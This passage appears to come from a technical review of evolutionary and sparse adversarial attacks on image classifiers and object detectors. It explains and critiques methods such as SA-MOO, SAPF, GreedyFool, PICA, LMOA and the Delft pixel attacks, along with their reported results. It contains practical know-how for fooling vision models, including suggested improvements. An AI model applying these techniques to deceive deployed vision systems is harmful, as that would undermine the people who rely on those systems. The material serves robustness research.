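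The rule can order any two candidates that do not tie, so non-dominated sorting becomes ordinary sorting, with one candidate in each rank. SA-MOO is therefore a minimum-norm attack with a pixel limit:

minimise ‖δ‖₂
subject to misclassification and ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k.

The second member of SA-MOO's final population ranks below the first on the same scale, so the attacker has no reason to choose it. Williams and Li nevertheless write in their conclusion that SA-MOO searches for a set of trade-off alternatives. To see how l2 varies with the number of pixels, the attacker would have to run SA-MOO again with other values of k. The dual-population attack of Tian and colleagues can return a front in one run because it keeps l0 and l2 as separate objectives.

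The rule is still a sensible way to run a single-objective search. The search first lowers the loss until a candidate succeeds, then automatically switches to shrinking the perturbation while keeping it adversarial. The first phase can be very short. On an ordinary ImageNet network with a limit of 150 pixels, the random search of Croce and colleagues needed a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 5,000 queries, an attack like SA-MOO can use nearly all of them to reduce the perturbation's size.

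During that second phase, SA-MOO has the weakness described earlier for searches that put success first. Once both members of its population are successful attacks, it discards any failed perturbation in the same round.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Williams and Li used 1,000 correctly classified images per model, with five target classes per image for targeted attacks. Their closest competitor is a version of Sparse-RS that they adapted to allow changes of 0 and to use SA-MOO's dominance rule. It keeps one candidate instead of two. The other three competitors are white-box attacks: the homotopy attack of Zhu and colleagues, SAPF and GreedyFool.

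Each cell below gives the success rate, the average number of changed pixels and the reported l2 size. The CIFAR-10 columns are for one adversarially trained model, and the last column is for MobileNet, an ordinary ImageNet network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 44.2%; 18.4; 11.9 | 84.4%; 15.0; 8.0 | 98.2%; 113; 40.5 |
| Adapted Sparse-RS | 44.2%; 21.2; 14.4 | 83.5%; 21.1; 14.3 | 97.7%; 135; 60.1 |
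| SA-MOO with ordinary dominance | 8.6%; 23.5; 21.1 | 82.5%; 19.6; 8.1 | 98.2%; 134; 68.5 |
| SAPF | 7.4%; 69.5; 13.0 | 49.2%; 57.8; 9.9 | 91.0%; 3,840; 55.3 |
| Homotopy | 13.8%; 141; 11.8 | 23.2%; 73.3; 4.2 | 87.5%; 802; 42.0 |
| GreedyFool | 2.4%; 1,001; 0.1 | 16.5%; 1,000; 0.1 | 38.8%; 1,127; 5.9 |

SA-MOO and the adapted Sparse-RS had almost the same success rates, but SA-MOO changed 13% to 29% fewer pixels. The two attacks share the dominance rule, the permitted changes and the basic mutation step, so the difference must come from SA-MOO's second candidate or the settings. Williams and Li tuned SA-MOO's mutation rate on 100 test images, using the same CIFAR-10 model as in the table, while the adapted Sparse-RS kept its original settings. Tuning could account for much of the gap. Running SA-MOO with one candidate and the tuned rate would show how much the second candidate contributes.

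The gap in visible quality was smaller. Williams and Li measured structural similarity, which is 1 for two identical images. On the CIFAR-10 model in the table, it averaged 0.93 for SA-MOO and 0.91 for the adapted Sparse-RS in targeted attacks, and 0.95 and 0.92 in untargeted ones. SA-MOO still causes some of the visible distortion that they criticise in earlier sparse attacks, because it sets every channel it changes to an extreme value. The defence of Zuo and colleagues, which repaints isolated extreme pixels, seems well suited to catching such attacks.

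Williams and Li also tested a defence that uses random noise to disrupt query-based attacks. On MobileNet it left SA-MOO's success rate at 98%, but the average number of changed pixels rose from 113 to 139 and the reported l2 size more than doubled, from 40.5 to 91.3. A random candidate with 150 positions changes about 146 pixels, so SA-MOO had hardly reduced the pixel count, and the defence had largely prevented its second phase from working.

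### Swapped captions and impossible sizes

The CIFAR-10 columns above reverse the labels in Williams and Li's caption, which gives 44.2% for untargeted attacks and 84.4% for targeted ones. That would be odd, since targeted attacks are harder. They also write that ordinary dominance performs much worse only in targeted attacks, which fits 8.6% against 44.2% but not 82.5% against 84.4%. Their supplementary results for the crossover test confirm the reversal, giving 84.4% for untargeted and 44.2% for targeted attacks on the same model.

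The caption for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier probably has a similar mistake. It lists untargeted success rates of 91.5% with the noise defence and 85.4% without it. But Williams and Li write that the defence slightly lowers success, and the white-box attacks appear only alongside the higher figure.

The l2 sizes are a more serious problem, because many of them are impossible for images with values between 0 and 1. No channel can change by more than 1, so a pixel adds at most 3 to the squared l2 size. For 18.37 pixels, the largest possible size is √(3 × 18.37), or 7.42, but the reported size is 11.92. Averaging over images cannot explain the excess, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. On one of the adversarially trained ImageNet models, the reported size is 45.25 for 134 pixels, but the maximum is 20.05.

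Williams and Li may have reported the squared norm. Before clipping, the squared norm equals the number of changed channels, so changing 18.37 pixels would give at least 18.37. Clipping can lower it. A squared norm of 11.92 averages 0.65 per pixel, which would fit two changed channels per pixel, each moving by about 0.57. Alternatively, they may have measured the perturbation after standardising the image, a common preprocessing step that enlarges pixel values.

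SA-MOO's advantage looks larger if the reported l2 sizes are squared norms. In targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 model, its reported l2 size is 17% below that of the adapted Sparse-RS. If these values are squared, the actual l2 sizes are 3.45 and 3.79, a difference of 9%. In untargeted attacks, the advantage would shrink from 44% to 25%.

### Why ordinary dominance did so badly

The drop from 44.2% to 8.6% clearly shows, as Williams and Li conclude, that the way an attack compares candidates matters. But the experiment is a poor test of multi-objective search in general, because ordinary dominance needs a population larger than two to be useful.

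Suppose the parents are C and D from the earlier example and the children are A and B. Ordinary dominance gives all four the same rank, but only two can survive. NSGA-II would break the tie by crowding distance and keep the ends of the front, A and D. The pseudocode for SA-MOO has no crowding distance and keeps the first two candidates in the list, where parents come before children. If the program follows the pseudocode, C and D survive and the search discards A and B, the two successful attacks.

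In such a search, a child generally has to dominate a parent to enter the population. A child that lowers the loss but changes one more channel is rejected, and so is a child that changes fewer channels but slightly raises the loss. This would be especially damaging to targeted attacks, which usually need a long series of improvements in the loss. Untargeted attacks need fewer, and ordinary dominance did nearly as well as the modified rule in most of the untargeted tests.

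The pixel counts also suggest that the search made little progress. Successful targeted attacks with ordinary dominance changed an average of 23.5 and 23.3 pixels on the two adversarially trained models, about as many as in the random starting candidates.

Their success rates also look like chance. The rate was between 8.4% and 9.0% on every CIFAR-10 model, with or without the noise defence, whereas the modified rule succeeded about twice as often on the ordinary classifier as on the adversarially trained ones. In untargeted attacks, ordinary dominance caused errors on 74% to 87% of images. If those errors were spread randomly among the nine wrong classes, 8% to 10% of images would be classified as the chosen target.

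A fairer ablation would use a population of perhaps 50 with crowding distance, and save the smallest successful perturbation found at any point. Ordinary dominance would probably still waste queries on tiny perturbations that fail, but it might lose far less efficiency than the reported figures suggest.

### How SAPF and GreedyFool work

SAPF, by Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, writes the perturbation as the product of a magnitude and a mask. For example, magnitudes of (0.3, 0.1, −0.4, 0.2) with the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) give the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The attack minimises

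‖δ ⊙ G‖₂² + λL(x + δ ⊙ G), subject to exactly k entries of the mask G being 1.

Here δ holds only the magnitudes, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so Fan and colleagues let each entry take any value from 0 to 1 and also require the mask to lie on a sphere centred on the point where every entry is ½. The masks with entries from 0 to 1 form a cube, and the sphere meets it only at its corners, where every entry is 0 or 1. The algorithm alternates between updating the magnitudes and the mask, and gradually enforces both conditions.

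*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds pixels one after another, choosing those with the largest gradients, and after each addition it adjusts all the pixels chosen so far. Once the attack succeeds, a second stage tries to remove the pixel with the smallest change. It rescales the remaining perturbation to many strengths and keeps the weakest version that still works. If none works, it restores the pixel and tries the next one.

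GreedyFool also uses a separate network to estimate how visible a change would be at each position, and avoids the positions where it would be most visible. In one test on ImageNet, this guidance raised the average number of changed pixels from 427 to 552. But it also lowered the accuracy of a detector trained to recognise the attacked images from 75% to 68%, a benefit that the pixel count alone does not measure.

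### Whether the white-box attacks had a fair test

All the white-box attacks do much better in other experiments. Zhu and colleagues ran SAPF, GreedyFool and their own homotopy attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without such a tight query budget. They count changed colour channels, while Williams and Li set their limit in pixels. These are the untargeted results:

| Attack | Zhu and colleagues: success; channels changed | Williams and Li: success; pixels changed |
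|---|---|---|
| SAPF | 100%; 352 | 65.2%; 105 |
| Homotopy | 100%; 72 | 35.0%; 53 |
| GreedyFool | 100%; 116 | 56.5%; 1,016 |

The networks differ, but Zhu and colleagues' task was harder in one respect, because they kept the largest change to any channel close to 0.05. Williams and Li removed that limit for the homotopy attack and GreedyFool, and SAPF has no such limit.

The query budget explains much of SAPF's result. Its original settings allow 2,000 gradient steps for the magnitudes and 2,000 for the mask in each round, with up to ten rounds and six values of the weight λ, or up to 240,000 steps in total. A budget of 1,000 runs out halfway through the first update of the magnitudes, when the mask still includes every pixel. Williams and Li report about 105 changed pixels, so they must have shortened these stages. Fan and colleagues report that SAPF, with its full budget, succeeded in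 every targeted attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, although it changed 563 channels on average and took about a minute per image.

The query budget is a less convincing explanation for GreedyFool. On CIFAR-10, with no limit on the size of each change, Dong and colleagues fooled the network on every image by changing an average of six pixels and a median of four. The first stage computes one gradient per added pixel in this setting, so it should succeed well within 1,000 queries on most images. The second stage tries up to 255 strengths for each pixel it removes and could run out of queries, but by then the attacker already has a successful perturbation.

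The numbers for GreedyFool look more like the result of a wrong setting. The attack is reported to change 1,016 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, which is not sparse. Across that many pixels, the reported l2 size of 0.16 means that a typical pixel changed by about one intensity level out of 255 (or three, if 0.16 is a squared norm). An attack with no limit on the size of each change would have no reason to make such small changes to so many pixels. Dong and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet when they set a very tight limit of 2.5 levels per channel.

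Giving black-box and white-box attacks the same number of queries is also questionable. A black-box attacker may have to pay for each query or risk detection, whereas a white-box attacker has the model and can run it as often as time allows, so running time would be a better measure for white-box attacks. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds per image for GreedyFool, 23 for homotopy and 100 for SAPF, so a time limit would rank the three very differently from a query limit.

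SA-MOO might still beat some of these attacks in a fair test where only a few pixels can change. Croce and colleagues limited several attacks to changing 50 colour channels on two ImageNet networks. After SAPF, the networks misclassified 21% and 18% of images, including those they got wrong without an attack. After the researchers' own random search with 10,000 queries, the figures were 93% and 89%. SAPF is weak when very few entries can change, a limit that random search handles easily.

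The white-box papers also contain something closer to an l0–l2 front than SA-MOO produces. Dong and colleagues ran GreedyFool on an ImageNet network with four limits on the change to each channel, and every run reached 100% success:

| Limit per channel (of 255 levels) | Pixels changed | l2 size | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 2.66 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 222.5 | 0.51 | 67.9% |
| 5 | 472 | 0.36 | 59.8% |
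| 2.5 | 1,121 | 0.28 | 50.0% |

None of these points dominates another. The detector is the same kind as before, and at the tightest limit it does no better than chance. Going from 27 to 222.5 pixels reduces the l2 size by 81%, while going from 472 to 1,121 reduces it by only 22%. Fan and colleagues similarly varied k in SAPF and also found that l2 fell as the attack changed more entries. An attacker without gradients could copy GreedyFool's sweep by replacing SA-MOO's changes of −1 and 1 with smaller steps, such as −0.1 and 0.1, and allowing more pixels. Each step size would give another point on the front.

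## Restricting the search to chosen regions of large images

SA-MOO handles large images by changing very few pixels. An evolutionary search that may change any pixel is harder, because every colour value is a variable. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 variables, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Two black-box attacks from 2021, PICA and LMOA, reduce the number of variables by perturbing only the parts of the image that seem to matter most to a classifier. Both minimise the probability of the true class and the l2 size of the perturbation.

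### Too many variables for the budget

An attacker who estimates a gradient by adjusting one colour value at a time needs about 150,000 queries for a single step. Random sampling also scales badly. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) explains that most directions in such a large space are not adversarial, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

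In its experiments, *PICA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) runs NSGA-II with 50 candidates and 10,000 queries per image, and mutation changes one variable per child on average. If the search covered a whole 224 × 224 image, those 10,000 or so mutations would reach at most 7% of the colour values. For the rest, the search could only recombine values from the 50 starting candidates.

### How PICA chooses its pixels

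PICA first computes an attention map, which estimates how much each part of the picture contributes to the predicted class. It uses class activation mapping, a technique for networks that end by averaging their feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid that records where the network detects a certain pattern. To score a class, the network averages each grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages, with different weights for each class. Class activation mapping uses the same weights to sum the grids themselves, which shows where in the picture the class score comes from.

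Suppose two feature maps have four locations each, (4, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0), and a class gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. The attention map is then (4, 1, 3, 0), and its average, 2, is the class score. The first location contributes most to the score and the last contributes nothing.

This calculation needs access to a network's internals, which a black-box attacker does not have. PICA therefore computes the map on a proxy, the small public network SqueezeNet, and assumes that the target model relies on similar parts of the picture. It keeps every pixel with a nonzero value in the map. In the example, this removes only the last location and treats the second, which has a value of 1, the same as the first.

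The next step halves the number of remaining pixels by keeping every other one in a chessboard pattern. Wang and colleagues reason that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so perturbing both would be redundant.

For an attack that minimises l2, this reasoning is doubtful, because perturbing half as many pixels requires a larger l2 size. Making pairs of neighbouring pixels change together would also halve the number of variables, without this increase. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) does this with larger blocks, by searching for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarging it so that each value covers a block of pixels. However, neighbouring pixels with similar colours can affect the score in opposite directions, in which case the effects of a shared change partly cancel out.

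The PICA and LMOA papers don't report how many variables remain. The chessboard step alone leaves 75,264 in a 224 × 224 image. If the attention map covered 40% of the picture, about 30,000 would remain, still ten times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Results and the choice of one example

Wang and colleagues attacked two networks with 100 ImageNet pictures. Their baseline was the block-based attack of Suzuki and colleagues, which uses MOEA/D. These are the shares of pictures that the networks classified correctly:

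| Network | No attack | Baseline | PICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 85% | 7% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 83% | 18% | 2% |

Assuming no picture went from misclassified to correctly classified, PICA's attack success rates were 100% and 98%, compared with 92% and 78% for the baseline. The two attacks differ in search algorithm and choice of variables, so the table doesn't show how much the attention map helped. In the tests that isolate the map and the chessboard step, Wang and colleagues used one picture each and judged the results by eye. They also don't report the average l2 size of the perturbations, although l2 size is one of their two objectives.

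Some of PICA's better image quality may come from its starting population. If each colour value the attack may change starts with a random change from the same range, the typical l2 size of the starting perturbation grows with the square root of the number of these values. Cutting that number from 150,528 to 30,000 would therefore shrink the starting perturbations by a factor of about 2.2.

Only a few of the candidates at the end of a run are adversarial, and PICA returns the one with the smallest l2 size. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for combining the objectives with a penalty, because the result depends on the penalty's weight. But they could have stated their final preference before the search, as "minimise l2 subject to misclassification", and avoided using queries on the part of the front where attacks fail.

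The selected examples also suggest that the search did not get close to the smallest adversarial perturbation. Such a perturbation lies just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class is barely more probable than the true one and so cannot have a probability much above 50%. Wang and colleagues list 13 attacks on pictures that the networks originally classified correctly, and in six of them the wrong class had a probability above 50%. ResNet-101, for example, classified a bottle cap as a baseball with 99.7% confidence. A binary search could have shrunk these perturbations with about ten more queries each.

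Inception-v3 classified one picture of a daisy as an ant before any attack, so no perturbation was needed. PICA's chosen example still raised the confidence in "ant" from 28.4% to 97.9%. Either the final population contained no very small perturbations, or the researchers did not apply their selection rule to this picture.

The journal version, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *PISA*, renames the chessboard step "pixel skipping".

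### LMOA's large-scale search

*Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* describes LMOA, which three of the researchers behind PICA also worked on. LMOA uses the same kind of SqueezeNet attention map as PICA, but replaces PICA's general-purpose evolutionary algorithm with MOEA/PSL, which is designed for many variables.

MOEA/PSL represents each candidate as a list of magnitudes and a mask of zeros and ones, which it multiplies together as SAPF does. In each generation, it trains two small neural networks on the non-dominated candidates, one to compress the masks and the other to compress the magnitudes. The algorithm can then produce children by recombining two parents in compressed form and expanding the result into a full perturbation. It makes the remaining children in the ordinary way, and adjusts the share of each kind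 according to how many survive. Training the networks takes computing time but no queries to the target model.

This lets one recombination change thousands of related variables in a coordinated way. However, the networks are trained only on candidates the search has already found, so they have little training data early in a run. MOEA/PSL also assumes that good solutions have many zeros, whereas the perturbation with the smallest l2 size usually changes nearly every variable.

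With 10,000 queries per image, LMOA reduced the accuracy of its two target networks to 0%, using perturbations with l2 sizes of 3.96 and 4.06. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 3.96 spread over a whole 224 × 224 image typically changes each value by 2.6 levels out of 255, compared with nearly 6 levels if it is concentrated in a fifth of the values.

These sizes are not especially small. The two-stage attack of Zhou and colleagues reached a median of 4.76 on ImageNet with 4,000 queries, using only labels, whereas LMOA also uses class probabilities. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ. The tests of LMOA's components use one or two images, too few to show whether the large-scale algorithm improves on PICA's simpler search.

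### Attacking from far away

PICA and LMOA assume that the most useful pixels lie on or near the object. The Butterfly Effect attack looks for the opposite, a small change in one part of a picture that disrupts the detection of objects elsewhere. Doan and colleagues give NSGA-II three objectives:

- make the perturbation small, as measured by a norm;
- worsen the detector's output as much as possible;
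- put the perturbation as many pixels away from the affected objects as possible.

The third objective still allows a perturbation close to an object to stay on the front if it is smaller or does more damage than the distant ones. In their experiments, however, Doan and colleagues also restricted changes to the right half of each picture, which halves the number of variables and guarantees some distance from objects on the left.

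They found that barely visible changes on the right side of an image could drastically alter what a detector identified on the left. DETR, a transformer-based detector, was more susceptible than YOLOv5, a single-stage detector. A plausible reason is that a transformer compares every part of an image with every other part, while YOLOv5's convolutions mainly combine nearby pixels.

For each front, Doan and colleagues show only the three extreme solutions, one per objective, which are the least useful for judging a trade-off. Because the starting candidates include a zero perturbation, the solution with the smallest perturbation is the unchanged image unless the researchers left it out. It would be more informative to show how much larger a perturbation must be to do the same damage from twice the distance.

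McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, build on EvoAttack, which perturbs the areas where a detector has found objects. Their version minimises a weighted sum of the detector's confidence, the number of changed pixels and the l2 size. The weights start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Whenever the search stalls for ten generations, the algorithm raises the weight on confidence by 5% and lowers the other two by 5%. It also tries restoring some changed pixels and keeps the result if the detector's confidence stays the same.

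On ten pictures, this version changed 60.8% fewer pixels than EvoAttack on average. Its perturbations were 30.9% smaller in l2 norm on Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector. On DETR, their l2 norm was about the same for one dataset and 10.2% higher for the other. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues take this to mean that perturbations for DETR can't be reduced as much. But if DETR responds strongly to distant pixels, as Doan and colleagues found, a search that concentrates on the objects may also miss smaller perturbations elsewhere.

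### What a fixed region does to the front

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) distinguishes the smallest perturbation that changes a label from the smallest one within a chosen subspace. The second can never be smaller than the first. In the earlier linear example with weights (4, 2, 2, 1), dividing the required shift of 5 by the norm of the available weights gives the smallest l2 size for each region:

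| Entries the attacker may change | Norm of their weights | Smallest l2 size |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 1.0 |
| First two | √20 | 1.118 |
| Last three | 3 | 1.667 |
| Last two | √5 | 2.236 |

The same factor applies to the whole front between the score and l2. If the attacker may change only the first two entries, every shift in the score requires a perturbation 11.8% larger than without this restriction, so the two fronts meet only at the unchanged image.

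In a large image, a random half of the pixels would contain about half of the sum of squared weights, so restricting the search to them would raise the smallest possible l2 size of the perturbation by about 41% (a factor of √2). PICA's chessboard step probably has a similar effect, since it selects pixels without regard to how strongly each affects the score. If the attention map kept pixels with 80% of the sum of squared weights, the chessboard step would reduce this to 40%, and the smallest possible perturbation would be 58% larger than without any restriction.

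A search with 10,000 queries may still do better inside the region. It ends far from the true front when it searches the whole image, but could come much closer to the region's front, which is worse but belongs to a smaller problem. With enough queries, the unrestricted search should overtake the restricted one. PICA's results are for a single query budget, so they don't show how many queries that would take.

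Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, make the related objection to attacks that change whole blocks of pixels that even unlimited queries cannot guarantee the best perturbation if the search space excludes it. Their own attack uses a map from a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first, but excludes none. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of an increase or decrease in the three colour channels, so one pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image. A full pass on a 224 × 224 image would take about 401,000, so with a realistic budget the pixel order also restricts the search. The attack further limits the search space by considering only changes of the maximum permitted size.

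Mancellari, Topal and Leprévost (2025), in *PoI+NBU*, restricted a targeted evolutionary attack to the pixels most relevant to either the original class or the target class. With the top 35% for each class, the attack needed far fewer generations than an unrestricted search, which they report as a 67.2% increase in speed. This figure comes from only two pictures, chosen because the attack worked on them in every setting. With the same setting, the attack succeeded on 56 of 100 pictures. On the 44 of these that still worked after enlargement to full resolution, the selected pixels covered an average of 70.4% of the image, so the restriction removed less than a third of the variables. With less than the top 10% for each class, the attack rarely succeeded.

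An attack can also restrict each step to part of the image without permanently excluding any pixels. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, optimise more than two million variables. Their attack, GARSDC, repeatedly picks a random patch of the image, divides it into parts and searches those, using smaller patches as the run continues. Despite the title, it combines its two objectives, fewer correct detections and more false ones, in an equally weighted sum.

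Liang and colleagues tested these steps with a limit of 4,000 queries per image, starting each version from the same kind of transferred perturbation. They measured mean average precision, a detection accuracy score where 1 is perfect. On the GFL detector, a genetic algorithm that searched the whole image reduced the score to 0.25. Random patches lowered it to 0.20, and dividing the patches lowered it to 0.18. On YOLOX, the whole-image search reduced the score to 0.42 and random patches lowered it to 0.29, but dividing the patches raised it slightly to 0.31. *Sensitive region aware black box adversarial attacks* starts from a map of sensitive regions and adapts the selection during the search.

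PICA could do something similar by searching only inside the attention map for its first few thousand queries and then allowing changes anywhere. Every perturbation found by then would still be valid in the larger search, with zeros outside the attention map.

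## One, two or many objectives with the same search operator

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella at TU Delft ran a cleaner comparison than the one between PICA and its baseline, because their attacks all create new candidates in the same way and differ only in their objectives and selection rule. *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested a single-objective attack, Pixel-SOO, against a two-objective one, Pixel-MOO. *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (2024) extended the comparison to five variants. All the attacks are untargeted and black-box, and they use the model's class probabilities.

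### Which objectives each variant minimises

Until the predicted class changes, the main objective, O1, is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Afterwards, it is minus the probability of the new class. If the top two probabilities are 0.46 and 0.45, O1 is 0.01 if the predicted class is unchanged and −0.46 if it has changed. Every successful attack therefore has a lower O1 than every failed one, and after the first success, lowering O1 further means increasing confidence in the wrong class. The other objective, O2, is the number of changed pixels.

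| Variant | Minimises | How it selects survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-SOO (2023), GADE (2024) | O1 | lowest O1 |
| Pixel-MOO (2023), NSGA-II-DE (2024) | O1 and O2 | non-dominated sorting, as in NSGA-II |
| MOEA/D-DE (2024) | O1 and O2 | weighted subproblems |
| NSGA-III-DE (2024) | O1 and O2 | reference points |
| AGE-MOEA-DE (2024) | O1 and O2 | estimated shape of the front |

Bartlett and colleagues call the last two variants "many-objective" because the underlying algorithms were designed for many objectives, but both variants have only two here. They leave a third objective, the size of the colour changes, to future work. The experiments therefore compare one objective with two, and compare several selection rules for two objectives.

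### How the search creates candidates and when it stops

A candidate is a list of changed pixels, each with a row, a column and a new colour. The search makes each child by applying one of three operators to a parent, with equal probability:

- **Add** changes one new pixel by random amounts, and sometimes a second, a third or more, with falling probability.
- **Delete** removes one pixel from the list, if the list has at least two.
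- **Change** recolours pixels already on the list by differential evolution, which combines the colours that three other candidates have at the same position.

As a side effect, the change operator often turns pixels black. If another candidate leaves a pixel unchanged, the formula treats that candidate's colour there as black, to stop the operator from accidentally restoring the original. A picture has 50,176 pixels and most candidates change fewer than 200, so two unrelated candidates rarely change the same one. When they don't, the formula combines three blacks and returns black. Bartlett and colleagues noticed that their attacks drift towards black pixels.

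The population is 20 in every variant. Each generation produces 20 children, and the best 20 of the 40 parents and children survive. In 2023, the search ran for at most 400 generations and stopped earlier if five generations had passed since its first success. In 2024, those numbers were 600 and 20.

### Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO

The 2023 study used 50 ImageNet pictures, each from a different class, that VGG19 classified correctly with 80% to 90% confidence. Bartlett and colleagues attacked each picture ten times on five networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152. They counted any change from a network's original prediction as a success, even though the networks other than VGG19 may have misclassified some pictures from the start.

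These are the averages for VGG16:

| | Pixel-SOO | Pixel-MOO |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 67 | 54 |
| Generations | 32 | 90 |
| Running time | 176 seconds | 547 seconds |

The two-objective search changed 19% fewer pixels but took about three times as long. It changed fewer pixels on 45 of the 50 pictures. In the most extreme case, it cut the number of changed pixels from 80 to 24 but took 32 minutes instead of five.

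Pixel-SOO was also more reliable. On VGG16 it succeeded in every run, while Pixel-MOO failed in some runs on a fifth of the pictures. The five networks gave 250 combinations of picture and network. Pixel-SOO had a significantly higher success rate in 49 of them and Pixel-MOO in none (Fisher's exact test). However, Pixel-MOO changed significantly fewer pixels in 170 combinations and Pixel-SOO in only one (Wilcoxon rank-sum test).

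The stopping rule may explain much of the 13-pixel gap on VGG16. For Pixel-SOO, Bartlett and colleagues reported the attack with the lowest O1 after the five extra generations, during which the search raised confidence in the wrong class. For Pixel-MOO, they reported the successful attack with the fewest pixels. Pixel-SOO added about 1.8 pixels per generation over the whole run, so five generations at that rate would account for about nine of the 13 pixels.

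### The comparison with BMI-FGSM

The 2023 study compared its attacks with one outside method, BMI-FGSM, which Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*. BMI-FGSM uses differential evolution to estimate the sign of the gradient. Each candidate holds +1 or −1 for every colour value, and the search looks for the pattern that most reduces the true class's lead when added to the image. The attack takes a small step in the best direction found, keeps the best fifth of the candidates and searches again. When it did not keep these candidates, success on ImageNet fell from 98.6% to zero.

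With the Delft settings, BMI-FGSM succeeded on only 11 of the 50 pictures on VGG16 and changed 8,872 pixels on average. Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO succeeded at least once on every picture. But Bartlett and colleagues allowed only 20 candidates and 400 generations, or 8,000 queries, while Lin and colleagues had used 100 candidates and needed an average of 861 generations, or about 86,000 queries, for the first success. Lin and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the true class had to drop out of the model's top five. The pixel counts are not comparable either, because BMI-FGSM limits the largest change to any value, not the number of pixels changed.

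BMI-FGSM also crashed on one picture. For a picture of a grey fox, its program started from the label "garbage truck", perhaps because of its preprocessing. One of its 11 successes took zero generations, which suggests that the network had misclassified that picture before the search began.

### How NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA select candidates

Like NSGA-II, both algorithms begin with non-dominated sorting, but they replace crowding distance. *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm* (Deb and Jain, 2014) introduces NSGA-III, which rescales the objectives and spreads reference points evenly over the region where the rescaled values add up to 1. NSGA-III then draws a line from the ideal point through each reference point and assigns every candidate to the nearest line. To fill the remaining places, it repeatedly takes a candidate from the line with the fewest survivors so far, which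 keeps the population spread out.

AGE-MOEA, which Panichella (2019) presented in *An Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm based on Non-Euclidean Geometry for Many-objective Optimization*, first rescales the objectives and estimates how the front curves from the candidate closest to its middle. It expresses the curvature as an exponent p. With two objectives, a middle point at (0.5, 0.5) gives p = 1, a straight front; (0.71, 0.71) gives p = 2, a quarter circle; and (0.25, 0.25) gives p = 0.5, a front that bends towards the ideal point. The algorithm then scores candidates by their closeness to the ideal point and their distance from the nearest other candidate, measuring both with the lp formula for that p. The estimate can be rough when the chosen candidate is off-centre, and *An Improved Pareto Front Modeling Algorithm for Large-scale Many-Objective Optimization* (Panichella, 2022) gives an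 example on a circular front where p comes out as 1.63 instead of 2.

Crowding distance needs replacing when there are more than two objectives. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that with three or more objectives, NSGA-II needs exponential time to find the whole front of a very simple problem, even with a large population. They trace this to the fact that crowding distance treats each objective separately. In one of their examples, five candidates have these values on four objectives:

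| Objective | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second | 101 | 99 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
| Fourth | 200 | 200 | 101 | 99 | 100 |

Candidate E is far from all the others. But its value of 100 on each objective lies between a 99 and a 101, so its crowding distance is 4 × 2/101, or 0.08. NSGA-II would therefore discard it first. This cannot happen with two objectives, because sorting non-dominated candidates by one objective also sorts them by the other in reverse. The Delft experiments therefore could not show the main advantage of NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA.

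### Results for the five variants

The 2024 study added 100 pictures, for a total of 150. It kept the same five networks and ten runs for each combination of picture and network, which made 7,500 runs per variant. Bartlett and colleagues used the Friedman test to check whether the variants' average ranks over the pictures differed, and the Nemenyi test to find which pairs of variants differed.

GADE was the fastest variant and had a significantly higher success rate than the other four. GADE and MOEA/D-DE both had a median success rate of 100%, but MOEA/D-DE's weaker results were worse than GADE's. NSGA-II-DE changed significantly fewer pixels than the rest. The paper shows pixel counts and running times mainly as charts, so the 2023 averages remain the clearest measure of both differences, at about a fifth fewer pixels and about three times the running time.

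GADE changed the second-fewest pixels. NSGA-III-DE, AGE-MOEA-DE and MOEA/D-DE all changed more, although they minimise the pixel count and GADE does not. Making the pixel count an objective helped with only one of the four selection rules.

NSGA-II may have benefited from the jump in O1 at the decision boundary. The smallest successful attack and the largest failed one are neighbours on the front, but their O1 values can be 0.4 or more apart. Both therefore get a large crowding distance and tend to survive, and they are the most useful candidates for finding a smaller successful attack.

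MOEA/D-DE did badly at keeping perturbations small. On one picture of a Welsh springer spaniel, it changed 6,098 pixels, while the other variants changed 16 to 48. It took fewer generations than the other two-objective variants, probably because some of its subproblems give nearly all the weight to O1 and so work much like GADE. But each generation took longer because its selection step takes a lot of computation.

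### Why a second objective slows the search

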